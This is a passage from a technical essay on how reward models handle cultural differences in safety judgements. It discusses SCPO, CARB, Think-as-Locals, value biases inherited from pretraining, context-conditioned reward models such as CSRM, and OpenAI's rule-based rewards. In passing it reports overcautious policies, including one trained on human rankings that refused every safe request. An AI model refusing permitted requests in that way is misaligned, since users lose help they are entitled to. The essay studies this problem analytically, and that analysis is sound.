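| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition | 62.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

With the small model, plain fine-tuning gained 3.6 points and the tuned method added another 1.3. Training on a random subset of the same size gave only 60.3%, so the selection of pairs mattered. With Tülu 3, the tuned method did slightly worse than no fine-tuning, and no version beat the general model by more than half a point.

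Even the gain on the small model is uncertain. Oh and colleagues included any country with more than 20 participants and held back 15% of them for testing, so a country near the minimum would have had only three or four people in the test set. The published percentages for Mexico are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs. Sampling error alone could easily shift a result on 122 pairs by 4 points, and by more when the pairs come from a handful of people. The researchers also describe no separate data for choosing τ and β, and they chose the values that scored best in tests on the same countries' preferences, which would tend to make the tuned method look better than it is.

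The contradicting pairs, where Chileans or Israelis rejected the general model's choice, matter most for transfer between populations. On these pairs, the tuned method adapted to their country matched their choices only 28.7% of the time, hardly more than plain fine-tuning.

Oh and colleagues do not regard this as a failure. They warn that high accuracy on these pairs may indicate a skewed model. Filtering alone did well on these pairs but much worse overall, which supports their warning. Many strong disagreements also look like mistakes. Some of the most extreme ones concern responses with stray computer code or rambling text that no country is likely to favour. Giving such pairs less weight is sensible.

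SCPO weights a label only by how strongly the general model disagrees with it, so it treats a firmly held local judgement the same way as a slip. Suppose the general model strongly ranks refusing the parent's question about wine as safer than allowing a small glass, and nearly everyone in some country thinks the opposite. SCPO would reduce the weight of those people's labels. With several raters per pair, a developer could tell the two cases apart, because different raters rarely make the same slip, so agreement among them would point to a shared conviction. PRISM's pairs each reflect the scores of only one rater, the person who held the conversation.

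PRISM is also not a safety dataset. Its participants asked about politics and religion, but also about mowing a lawn, learning Japanese and writing a poem about family. Many of the differences that SCPO picks out concern tone or depth of explanation. All of the data is in English, including that from Chile and Mexico. Participants chose their own topics, so Mexicans and Canadians ranked different pairs. Different accuracies in the two countries may therefore reflect what people talked about more than what they value.

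Oh and colleagues also checked whether the adapted models' scores matched national answers to opinion surveys. The average similarity rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, though it fell slightly in Australia. They tested only four countries, which they chose because SCPO had already done well there on PRISM.

### When the candidate responses are too alike

Rankings can hide disagreement even when the raters come from many countries. Raters can rank only the responses they are shown, which usually come from one language model or a few similar ones. If a model answers the wine question 95% of the time by explaining that law and custom vary, about 90% of randomly drawn pairs will contain two versions of that explanation. Raters in Denmark and Saudi Arabia may agree on which version is clearer. They would disagree about the small glass, but they are rarely shown a pair that raises it.

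Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset with 233,000 comparisons from five countries, was built by sampling candidate responses in ways that make them differ more from one another. As Ali and colleagues summarise the research behind it, 21 leading language models showed much less variation in preferences than 15,000 people in five countries did. This lack of variety limits which preferences a dataset can record. Recruiting more raters does not help, because raters can't choose an opinion that none of the candidate responses expresses.

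A reward model trained on pairs of near-identical responses learns mostly about style and little about which values a community holds. If the test pairs are near-identical too, the model may appear to transfer well between countries only because the test leaves out the subjects on which they differ.

### How to test transfer between populations

A proper test of transfer needs two populations to rank the same pairs independently. Researchers train one reward model on the first population's rankings and measure how well it predicts the second population's rankings on new prompts. They train another reward model on the same number of labels from the second population. If both models do equally badly, the problem is a hard task or a weak network, not the source of the labels.

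The pairs should contain real alternatives, such as a direct answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Some should cover subjects on which people from either community expect disagreement. Others should resemble the request for help with killing people at a festival, where a difference between the populations would more likely come from careless raters or a bad translation than from real disagreement. All raters should have the same instructions and know where the user lives and what the law there allows.

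If the populations speak different languages, one of them will have to read translations. A third group of bilingual raters can help show whether the translation affects the rankings. Half of them judge each version, and if the two halves rank a pair differently, the wording is probably responsible. Bilingual raters can't replace the two main groups, though, because they may not be typical of either.

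Agreement within the target population sets the ceiling. If two Danes agree on a pair only 65% of the time, nobody should expect a Dane and an American to do better. Suppose that 80% of raters in each population prefer the same response on most pairs, but that the majorities are opposed on one pair in five:

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Two raters from the target population agree | One rater from each population agree |
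|---|---|---|---|
| Same majority | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Opposite majorities | 20% | 68% | 32% |
| All pairs | 100% | 68% | 61% |

Overall agreement falls by only 7 points, from 68% to 61%, although a fifth of the rankings are reversed. Without the 68% for comparison, 61% would look like ordinary noise. A test should therefore report reversals separately from overall agreement and break them down by subject.

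A reward model can match individual labels somewhat more often than two people agree with each other, because it can always predict the majority's choice. In this example, it could match at most 80% of individual labels from the target population, while a model that perfectly reproduced the other population's majorities would match 68%. For real data, researchers can estimate the maximum by using most of the raters for each pair to predict the choices of the rest.

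The SCPO results are hard to interpret without a known ceiling on accuracy. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which two people agreed on 63–67% of comparisons. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement would imply that a perfect reward model could match about 75% of individual choices. An accuracy of 63.4% might then leave plenty of room for improvement, or very little if Chileans and Israelis disagree among themselves more than the people in those studies did.

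Finding reversals on particular pairs also takes many raters. If 60% of one population and 40% of another prefer a response, researchers need about 95 people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares are 80% and 20%, they need fewer than ten from each. Ali and colleagues' study comes closest to this design. People in two countries judged the same responses, but they gave ratings instead of rankings, and each response had only about three raters across both countries.

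With hundreds of pairs, some reversals will appear by chance. Researchers can use one set of raters to find candidate pairs and then ask new people from the same communities to rank them again. The second round also shows whether country is the right way to group raters. If the new raters split by religion or age in both countries, a reward model trained on national labels would still give many people in each country a ranking they disagree with.

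## Preferences that do not come from the safety labels

A reward model may not have learned its ranking of a contested pair from its raters, although tests of transfer assume that it did. For example, one response might allow a 16-year-old a small glass of wine while the other refuses. A dataset of 100,000 pairs can include none about teenagers and alcohol, but the reward model will still score both responses. Those scores depend partly on the language model the developer started from and partly on superficial features of the text.

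### How a response gets a score without a label

If a developer trains only the scalar head, whose weights turn the last token's hidden state, *h*(*x*, *y*), into the score, each safe-unsafe pair shifts those weights in proportion to

$$\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[h(x,y_s)-h(x,y_u)\big]$$

The weights can therefore change only in directions in which the two responses of some training pair differ. If most pairs contrast a response that helps with a crime with one that refuses, training will adjust the weights to distinguish those two kinds of text. One of the wine responses is also a refusal, so it may score higher simply because it resembles a refusal to help with bribery. The wine responses also differ in ways that the training pairs never did, such as how much they defer to family custom, and the weights keep their starting values in those directions.

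Also training the earlier layers changes the hidden states, but the preference data is tiny compared with the text the language model was first trained on. Two reward models trained on the same labels could fit them equally well and still rank the wine responses differently.

### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences between reward models based on Llama, Meta's family of language models, and Gemma, Google's. They used exhaustive token search, which gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so researchers don't have to guess which answers to test. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference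 data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

To measure the difference, the team used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("friends", "love"). They scored 263 of these words with ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 versions of the question. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

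The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did as answers to "the best thing", and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing". They were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When the researchers searched the whole vocabulary that the models shared, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both families, on average by five to none for Gemma and by 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

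A second dictionary covered moral values. When the question asked for the best thing in the world, words about authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma. These differences could matter for safety, since concern for care and purity partly explained regional differences in what D3CODE participants found offensive. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction when the question asked for the worst thing. If "obedience" scores well as both the best and the worst thing, the score probably reflects the word more than its moral worth. The results for care are more convincing because they reversed.

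The split between agency and communion was already there before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns, both before and after the companies had trained the models to follow instructions. They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in direct preference optimisation, one can read such a reward from the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The plain ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

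$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

where *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's. "Freedom" came top, and "Love" came last apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

### How much preference data it takes

The team then trained its own reward models from the two small language models, using the same pairs, settings and pairwise loss for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. On samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the gap shrank as the sample size grew. Christian and colleagues estimate that offsetting the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

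Training on many pairs did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different language models. A reward model based on Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion words more strongly than the Gemma version did. The gap between the Qwen and Llama versions remained after training on 106,000 pairs, and on the first dataset it seemed to widen during training. Two reward models from another team, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method deliberately preserves much of the original language model.

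The results show that reward models trained on the same labels can give different scores on questions that the labels hardly cover. They do not show which family is closer to the views of any particular country. One-word answers to an abstract question are also very different from advice to a parent, and the researchers did not train a policy on these reward models, so it is unclear how much of the difference a user would notice.

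### Which Americans the scores resemble

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with people directly, using opinion surveys. The main data came from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. A reward model scores each possible answer *c* to a question *q*, and a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

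Elle then measured the distance between these shares and the shares of a group's members who chose each answer. If the answers run along a scale, the distance is how many steps the shares would have to move for the two sets to match. Dividing the distance by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match.

The seven open reward models in the study predate 2025. Their overall alignment varied a lot. On PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people from many countries, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for participants as a whole. But the models were much more alike in which groups they matched best. In the Pew data, people from the American South and people with less formal education came out ahead, as did people earning under $30,000 a year. Some religious groups and people with strong political views came out behind. The average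 correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, but it depended on the kind of group:

| Groups ranked by | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

One of the seven models came from the Safe RLHF project, whose raters were probably in China. Its ranking of the groups was broadly similar to those of the other models, although one would expect it to favour different groups if the raters' own opinions had determined the results.

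This consistency may have a less interesting explanation. Suppose a question has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One group splits evenly among them, while 70% of another group strongly agree and 10% choose each of the other answers. A reward model that gives all four answers the same score has an alignment of 1 with the divided group and 0.7 with the other. It seems to favour the first group even though it favours no answer. People with strong political views tend to give concentrated answers, so reward models with small score gaps could match them poorly for this reason alone. Checking which group's most popular answer gets the highest score would avoid the problem.

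Elle also tried telling the reward models whose views to reflect by prompting them with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question with a group member's reply. None of these reliably brought the scores closer to the group's answers. The models had not been trained to use such information.

### CARB: ten cultures and four kinds of question

The clearest evidence about surface cues comes from CARB, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark, which has 8,576 questions in ten languages. This is a different team from the one that studied divided raters. Each language stands for a culture, although Arabic covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and English covers the United States and Britain. The questions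 concern everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Each has four responses, only one of them right, so guessing would score 25%.

For questions about knowledge and values, the team gave a strong language model the correct background material and asked it to write the right answer. They produced wrong answers by giving other models material about a different culture. A question about China, for example, might come with notes on American or Mexican customs. The wrong answers are therefore fluent and plausible, unlike the machine-translated unsafe responses in MM-Eval.

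These are the results for two language models acting as judges and for the best ordinary reward model:

| Culture, by language | Qwen3-235B, as judge | GPT-4.1, as judge | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4% | 85.3% | 78.1% |
| Chinese | 81.4% | 78.3% | 74.9% |
| Thai | 79.8% | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Vietnamese | 78.4% | 73.5% | 69.9% |
| Japanese | 78.1% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Russian | 78.0% | 76.9% | 71.5% |
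| Korean | 76.4% | 77.5% | 74.0% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 73.7% | 69.2% |
| English | 71.5% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| Arabic | 69.9% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Average | 76.5% | 75.9% | 73.0% |

Across the 50 best models, Zhang and colleagues found higher scores in languages with more training text. The top two judges don't fit this pattern well, since they did better in Thai than in English or Spanish. The questions also differ between cultures, so a low score in Arabic may partly reflect harder questions.

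Safety was the easiest subject, with most leading models scoring near 80%, and values were the hardest. The safety questions come from datasets of toxic language, and some responses came from models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. Many of these pairs are probably closer to the festival request than to the wine question, so the safety scores are not good evidence that reward models handle cultural differences in safety well.

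CARB also tests knowledge of a culture more than agreement with its members. Students checked a sample of the responses against reference material, using machine translation. They agreed 72% of the time on whether the right answers were appropriate and 81% of the time on whether the wrong ones were false. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, which records how opinion divides within each country, but CARB accepts only one answer to each.

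### What happens when the country's name disappears

A reward model could do fairly well on CARB by relying on surface features, for instance by rewarding any response that names the right country. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 100 knowledge questions each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They altered the responses in four ways and measured how much the scores changed.

| Change | Altered response | How a good reward model's score should change |
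|---|---|---|
| Cultural content | Guests in Japan should keep their shoes on | A lot |
| Explicit label | Guests should take off their shoes | Little |
| Language | The original sentence in another language | Little |
| Wording | In Japan, visitors remove their footwear on arrival | Little |

For all of the ten models tested except the best ordinary reward model and the two best judges, superficial changes affected the scores more than changes to the content did. Such a reward model might give a high score to any answer about wine that begins "In Denmark", whatever advice follows.

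The test is a little harsh, because someone who asks a question in Chinese usually wants an answer in Chinese, so it is reasonable to score an Arabic one lower. Removing the country's name can also make a response vaguer. For the judges, the researchers measured how likely the model was to write each response, which any change of language can affect. The comparison between models is more informative than any single result because all ten were tested on the same changes. Models with higher CARB scores did better.

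### Think-as-Locals

The team's remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write criteria for a good answer in the relevant culture before it compares two responses. For the wine question, the judge might write that families in that country often let teenagers taste wine at dinner, then check each response against this.

Training uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A second reward measures how much writing the criteria first raises the judge's probability of the correct verdict, compared with answering immediately. This discourages criteria that are irrelevant to the decision.

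Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, on CARB and on M-RewardBench, a translated test of general quality. They also retrained RM-R1, an existing judge that reasons before it decides, on the same data:

| Judge | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-as-Locals, 7 billion parameters | 62.6% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
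| Think-as-Locals, 14 billion | 63.6% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Think-as-Locals, 32 billion | 71.4% | 84.3% | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion, retrained | 54.6% | 75.5% | 77.8% | 79.2% |

The gains on CARB are large, and after training, the judge's probabilities depended more on cultural content and less on surface features. But RM-R1 gained 21 points from the new data alone and finished only 3 points behind Think-as-Locals at the same size, so most of the improvement seems to come from the data. Some of it may be specific to the benchmark, if the team made its training pairs the same way as CARB's.

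The "locals" in the name are imaginary. The judge writes the criteria from what it has read about a culture, and nobody from that culture has to approve them. This can work well for widely known customs. Where people in a country disagree, the judge must choose a side or write criteria vague enough to fit both.

### Benchmark scores and stereotypes

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a general test such as RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared those scores with results on social questions, all in English, for 24 models. Thirteen were reward models and eleven were policies trained with DPO, scored by their implicit reward. In the stereotype test, a model scores two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

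| Measure | Correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37, not significant |
| Size of gender bias in a separate pronoun test | −0.09, not significant |

A high benchmark score is thus a fair sign that a model recognises plainly unsafe or immoral answers, but a poor guide to gender bias. An overall bias score can also hide differences between subjects. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely used reward model, chose the continuation that contradicted the stereotype in 49% of cases overall, which looks neutral, but the figure was 60% for religion, 57% for race, 42% for occupation and 36% for gender.

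Even tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM, another reward model, showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in the pronoun test, but in another test it chose the continuation that contradicted a gender stereotype only 33% of the time.

A model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant sentences. InternLM2-7B, the best of five closely studied models at avoiding stereotypes, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. The other four did so in 5–13% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B chose the relevant sentence much more often, so its apparent bias depended heavily on the wording of the task.

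The base model also seems to matter here. Within each family of base models, the link between benchmark scores and avoiding racial or religious stereotypes disappeared, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the family is the better predictor. This fits the findings on Llama and Gemma, but it is weaker evidence, because models from the same family often share training data and date from about the same time. The pronoun test also suggests other causes. Its five closely studied models were trained on partly overlapping preference data, and three of them were based on Llama, yet some favoured "he", some "she" and some neither.

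### Would better coverage remove these effects?

The evidence partly supports the view that these preferences all come from gaps in the training data. The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, and RM-R1 improved greatly on CARB once its training included pairs about culture. If the language model determines what the labels leave open, a developer can collect more labels on contested subjects.

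The cases where the gap persisted do not refute the reply either, because Christian and colleagues added more pairs that were general, not pairs about freedom, love or family. A better test would be to add, say, 500 labelled pairs about teenagers and alcohol to the training data of reward models based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and check whether the models rank new responses on that subject the same way as each other.

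A developer can use the same idea to find gaps in the labels. If two reward models with different base models are trained on the same labels but rank a pair differently, the labels probably don't determine how to rank that pair. Agreement is less informative, because the two base models may share a bias, as Gemma and Qwen do towards communion words.

Coverage is expensive, however. Collecting 20 pairs on each of 200 sensitive subjects in 50 countries would take 200,000 pairs, or a million labels with five raters per pair. The developer would also have to know the subjects in advance, which may take native speakers, as in the Aya study. The new pairs also need the right contrasts, because if every Danish pair names Denmark only in the better response, the reward model can learn to favor any response that names Denmark.

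More labels also can't resolve disagreements among raters. With enough pairs about wine from every community, the score would depend less on the choice between Llama and Gemma and more on people's judgements, but it would still be a single compromise between those judgements.

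## Reward models that take the culture or the standard as input

An ordinary reward model's input doesn't identify the community, so its single score has to be a compromise between communities. A conditioned reward model also takes a context *z*, such as the name of a country or a page of safety rules, and computes a score *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*) for the prompt *x* and response *y*.

### How one model can hold two orders

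Training barely changes. Each ranking label now comes with a context, and the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,z)-r(x,y_-,z)\big)$$

where *y*<sub>+</sub> is the response that the rater preferred. If communities *g* and *h* order responses *a* and *c* differently, the model needs *r*(*x*, *a*, *g*) > *r*(*x*, *c*, *g*) and *r*(*x*, *a*, *h*) < *r*(*x*, *c*, *h*). These inequalities involve four different numbers, so both can be true.

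Suppose 90% of raters in *g* think that a response allowing a 16-year-old a small glass of wine is safer than a refusal to answer, and only 20% of raters in *h* agree. If both communities give equal numbers of labels and the reward model gets no context, 55% of the labels favor the wine response, and the best-fitting gap between its score and the refusal's is 0.20. If the model takes the community as context, the best-fitting gaps are 2.20 for *g* and −1.39 for *h*, so it ranks the wine response higher for *g* and the refusal higher for *h*, as the majority in each community did.

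The context has to affect how responses score relative to one another. If the network computed the score of response *y* to prompt *x* in context *z* as *r*(*x*, *y*) + *k*(*x*, *z*), the second term would cancel in every comparison and all communities would get the same ranking of responses. A language model that reads the context, prompt and response as one text can learn this effect, but only from training pairs whose order depends on the context.

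The policy needs the context too. If a developer trains one policy on rewards from many contexts but leaves *z* out of the policy's own input, the average reward for a response is

$$\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,r(x,y,z)$$

which is again one number per response. In the wine example, with both communities equally likely, the average gap is 0.41 in favour of the small glass. This differs from the 0.20 that ordinary training gives, because it averages the scores instead of the votes. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, count this as an advantage of explicit contexts: the developer can choose how to combine them and need not accept the Borda rule. But averaging scores assumes that one point means the same amount of harm in every community, and rankings can't establish that.

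### The cost of guessing the context

Pitis and colleagues also show where the errors of such a system come from. Let Δ<sub>z</sub> be the true gap between two responses in context *z*, and let a hat mark the reward model's estimate. If *c* is the right context and *ĉ* is the one that the system assumes, then

$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|\;\le\;\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|+\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

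The first term on the right is the reward model's error when it has the right context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. Suppose the true gap for a Danish family is 2, and the model estimates 1.5 with the right context. If the system wrongly assumes a community that forbids alcohol, for which the model estimates −2, the two terms are 0.5 and 3.5. The second term grows as the reward model gets better at telling communities apart, so giving the wrong culture to a more culturally sensitive model does more damage.

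A chatbot rarely has direct information about a user's community. Language and location are weak clues, since a parent who writes in Danish from Copenhagen may be a Muslim who would never serve wine. One option is to weight each community's scores by the estimated probability that the user belongs to it. Suppose the answer allowing a small glass scores 2 in a community that allows a taste and −2 in one that forbids alcohol, while the answer that law and custom vary scores 1 in both. The answer allowing a small glass then has the higher average only if the estimated probability that the parent belongs to the first community is above 75%.

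The system could also ask the user, or learn from the user's choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, choose between responses as each user would. Their reward model matched 53% of the choices without a profile and 80% with the true one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from earlier choices, the reward model matched 64% with 2 choices and 76% with 32. Learning from choices avoids assumptions based on nationality. However, real people are probably less consistent than a language model simulating a user, and few would rank 32 pairs of answers before using the system.

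### A culture, a situation or a written standard

The context can be more or less specific, and whatever it omits, the reward model has to fill in from its training.

| Context | Example for the wine question | What the reward model must fill in |
|---|---|---|
| A named culture | "Denmark" | What people there think, and how far they agree |
| A described situation | "A family dinner at home in Denmark, with grandparents who don't drink" | Which norms matter here |
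| A written standard | "Answers may describe a supervised taste at home where the law allows it, but never more than one glass" | Whether the response meets the rule |

Think-as-Locals, the judge trained on the CARB benchmark, mixes these types, because it starts from a culture and writes its own standard.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples to test how well reward models use context. In each example, the context alone determines which of two responses is better. In one, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and one response concentrates on nutrition and history while the other concentrates on economics. The first is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the second for a student entering a business competition.

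| Context | Ordinary reward model | Same model after training on reversals | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| One-sentence criterion | 87% | 99% | 90% |
| Scenario | 75% | 96% | 75% |
| General user profile | 71% | 80% | 74% |

Accuracy was highest when the context stated directly what mattered. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, which were meant to be easy, so accuracy would probably be lower on real disputes.

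A reward model may also ignore the context in its input. In another test, the context was an instruction to rate bad responses higher. A model that followed it should have agreed with a set of real users' original votes much less than half the time, but the ordinary reward model agreed with 65% of them and the version trained on reversals with 52%.

### One response under a strict and a lenient guideline

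Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, applied the idea to written safety standards. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model, or CSRM, takes a conversation, a final response and a list of harm categories, each with a guideline on what is allowed. It is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". The log-odds of the two words serve as the score:

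$$s(x,y,z)=\log\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid x,y,z)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y,z)}$$

An ordinary ranked pair has two responses and one standard. CSRM trains on some of these, but most of its pairs have one response and two standards. A response should look safer under a lenient guideline than under a strict one, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y,z_{\text{lenient}})-s(x,y,z_{\text{strict}})-m\big)$$

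where *m* is a margin. If the model gives a response a 70% chance of being safe under the lenient guideline and 30% under the strict one, the gap is 1.69. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.41. The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would teach the model that stricter guidelines make a response safer. This must be a misprint, given how the trained model behaves.

No person has to label these pairs, provided that one guideline really is stricter than the other. To write the guidelines, a language model lists the kinds of violation within a category, such as "severed body parts" under violence, and puts them in order of severity. Another prompt then asks for guidelines that forbid the worst two kinds and allow the rest, or forbid the worst five, and so on. Language models do not always follow such instructions, so Jiang and colleagues test every pair of guidelines:

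1. A safety classifier applies both guidelines to conversations from the category.
2. The researchers count the conversations that are unsafe under the lenient guideline (*n*), and how many of these are also unsafe under the strict one (*k*).
3. From *k* and *n*, they calculate a lower limit for the true proportion, with 95% confidence, and keep the pair only if this limit is above 0.95.

When *n* is 59, the test allows no exceptions, and when it is 93, it allows one. The test checks that the strict guideline forbids everything the lenient one does, but not that it forbids anything more, so two guidelines with the same effect would pass. Jiang and colleagues checked 100 surviving pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85% of cases, so a fair number of the training labels are doubtful.

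The ranking loss needs a classification loss to set the boundary between safe and unsafe, as in Safe RLHF's cost model. Jiang and colleagues' classification loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

The classification data includes categories that a language model invented for particular conversations. Some would make a conversation unsafe and others would leave it safe, so the right label depends on which categories are in the list. Including them helped CSRM apply unfamiliar standards. On CoSApien, a benchmark of written policies for particular organisations, CSRM had an F1 score of 94.6%, against 86.9% for the best other model. (F1 combines how many unsafe responses a model catches with how many of the responses it flags are in fact unsafe.) Without the invented categories, CSRM scored 81.5%.

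When picking the guideline under which a response was safer, CSRM was right 78% of the time on data from BeaverTails and 65% on data from WildGuard. The best other models scored 65% and 60%, but they were not trained on this task, and the test pairs were made by the same procedure as CSRM's training pairs.

### What happens when a standard is silent

Jiang and colleagues also took BeaverTails responses that broke a rule in one category and changed only the standard:

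| The standard's treatment of the category | Responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| Forbids it | 84.3% |
| Does not mention it | 71.8% |
| Expressly allows it | 13.5% |

CSRM clearly responds to explicit permission, but deleting a rule had little effect because the model fell back on norms from its training. A community would therefore have to write down every view that differs from those norms, such as seeing no harm in wine at a family dinner. Nobody can foresee every subject, so in practice much of each local standard will come from the original rater pool or the base model.

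The team then trained policies on five of the CoSApien standards, multiplying each safety score by a helpfulness score to get the reward. These are the results for a standard called "Arab Publisher", with a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE++:

| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a fixed safety classifier | 0.622 | 4.456 | 2.756 |
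| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.916 | 3.800 | 3.475 |
| CSRM | 0.766 | 4.750 | 3.603 |

With this algorithm, CSRM led to the best combined score under all five standards, while the plain Llama model led to a safer policy under each. Jiang and colleagues regard the Llama-trained policies as overcautious. That may be fair for a language-learning company, but a publisher whose readers would consider a breach blasphemous might well choose the safer, less helpful policy. The formula for the combined score fixes the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, regardless of the publisher's preference.

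### Rules added straight to the reward

A developer can also use a written standard without training a reward model on it. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, broke their safety policy into yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability φ<sub>i</sub> that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

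$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* come from ranked examples. The rules define which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable. For a request that the policy should refuse, a brief apology with a clear refusal is ideal, a judgemental refusal is less good, and compliance is unacceptable. A language model wrote four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the researchers chose weights to minimise

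$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. This loss is zero once the better response leads by a full point, so it doesn't keep widening gaps as the Bradley-Terry loss does. With about 20 weights to fit, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's prompts.

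Researchers on the team then compared three policies without knowing which was which:

| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules prevented most of the unnecessary refusals but allowed a few more unsafe answers. Part of the difference came from the human data, which at first contained too few examples of bad refusals to safe requests. The policy trained on that data refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, but more balanced rankings might have reduced the difference further.

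Rules appeal to developers with users in many countries because they are easy to change. A rule that any helpline must operate in the user's country would have corrected for the annotators' preference for an American hotline without new rankings. But each trained policy reflects one set of rules, so a second community with different rules needs another training run. CSRM can take a new standard without retraining the reward model, although the policy still has to learn from the new scores.

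The grader's accuracy matters too. OpenAI's largest grader judged about 94% of the propositions correctly, and its smallest about 44%. Even a perfect score would only mean that the grader matched the labels researchers gave the test set, and people from different cultures may disagree about when a refusal sounds judgemental.

Mu and colleagues leave the question of who writes the rules to others. People can read a written standard and object to it before training begins, which is much harder with 300,000 rankings. This advantage is limited, though. Anyone can read that the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines count unauthorised protests as harmful, but the protesters had no part in writing them.

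### CRISP and norms that nobody states

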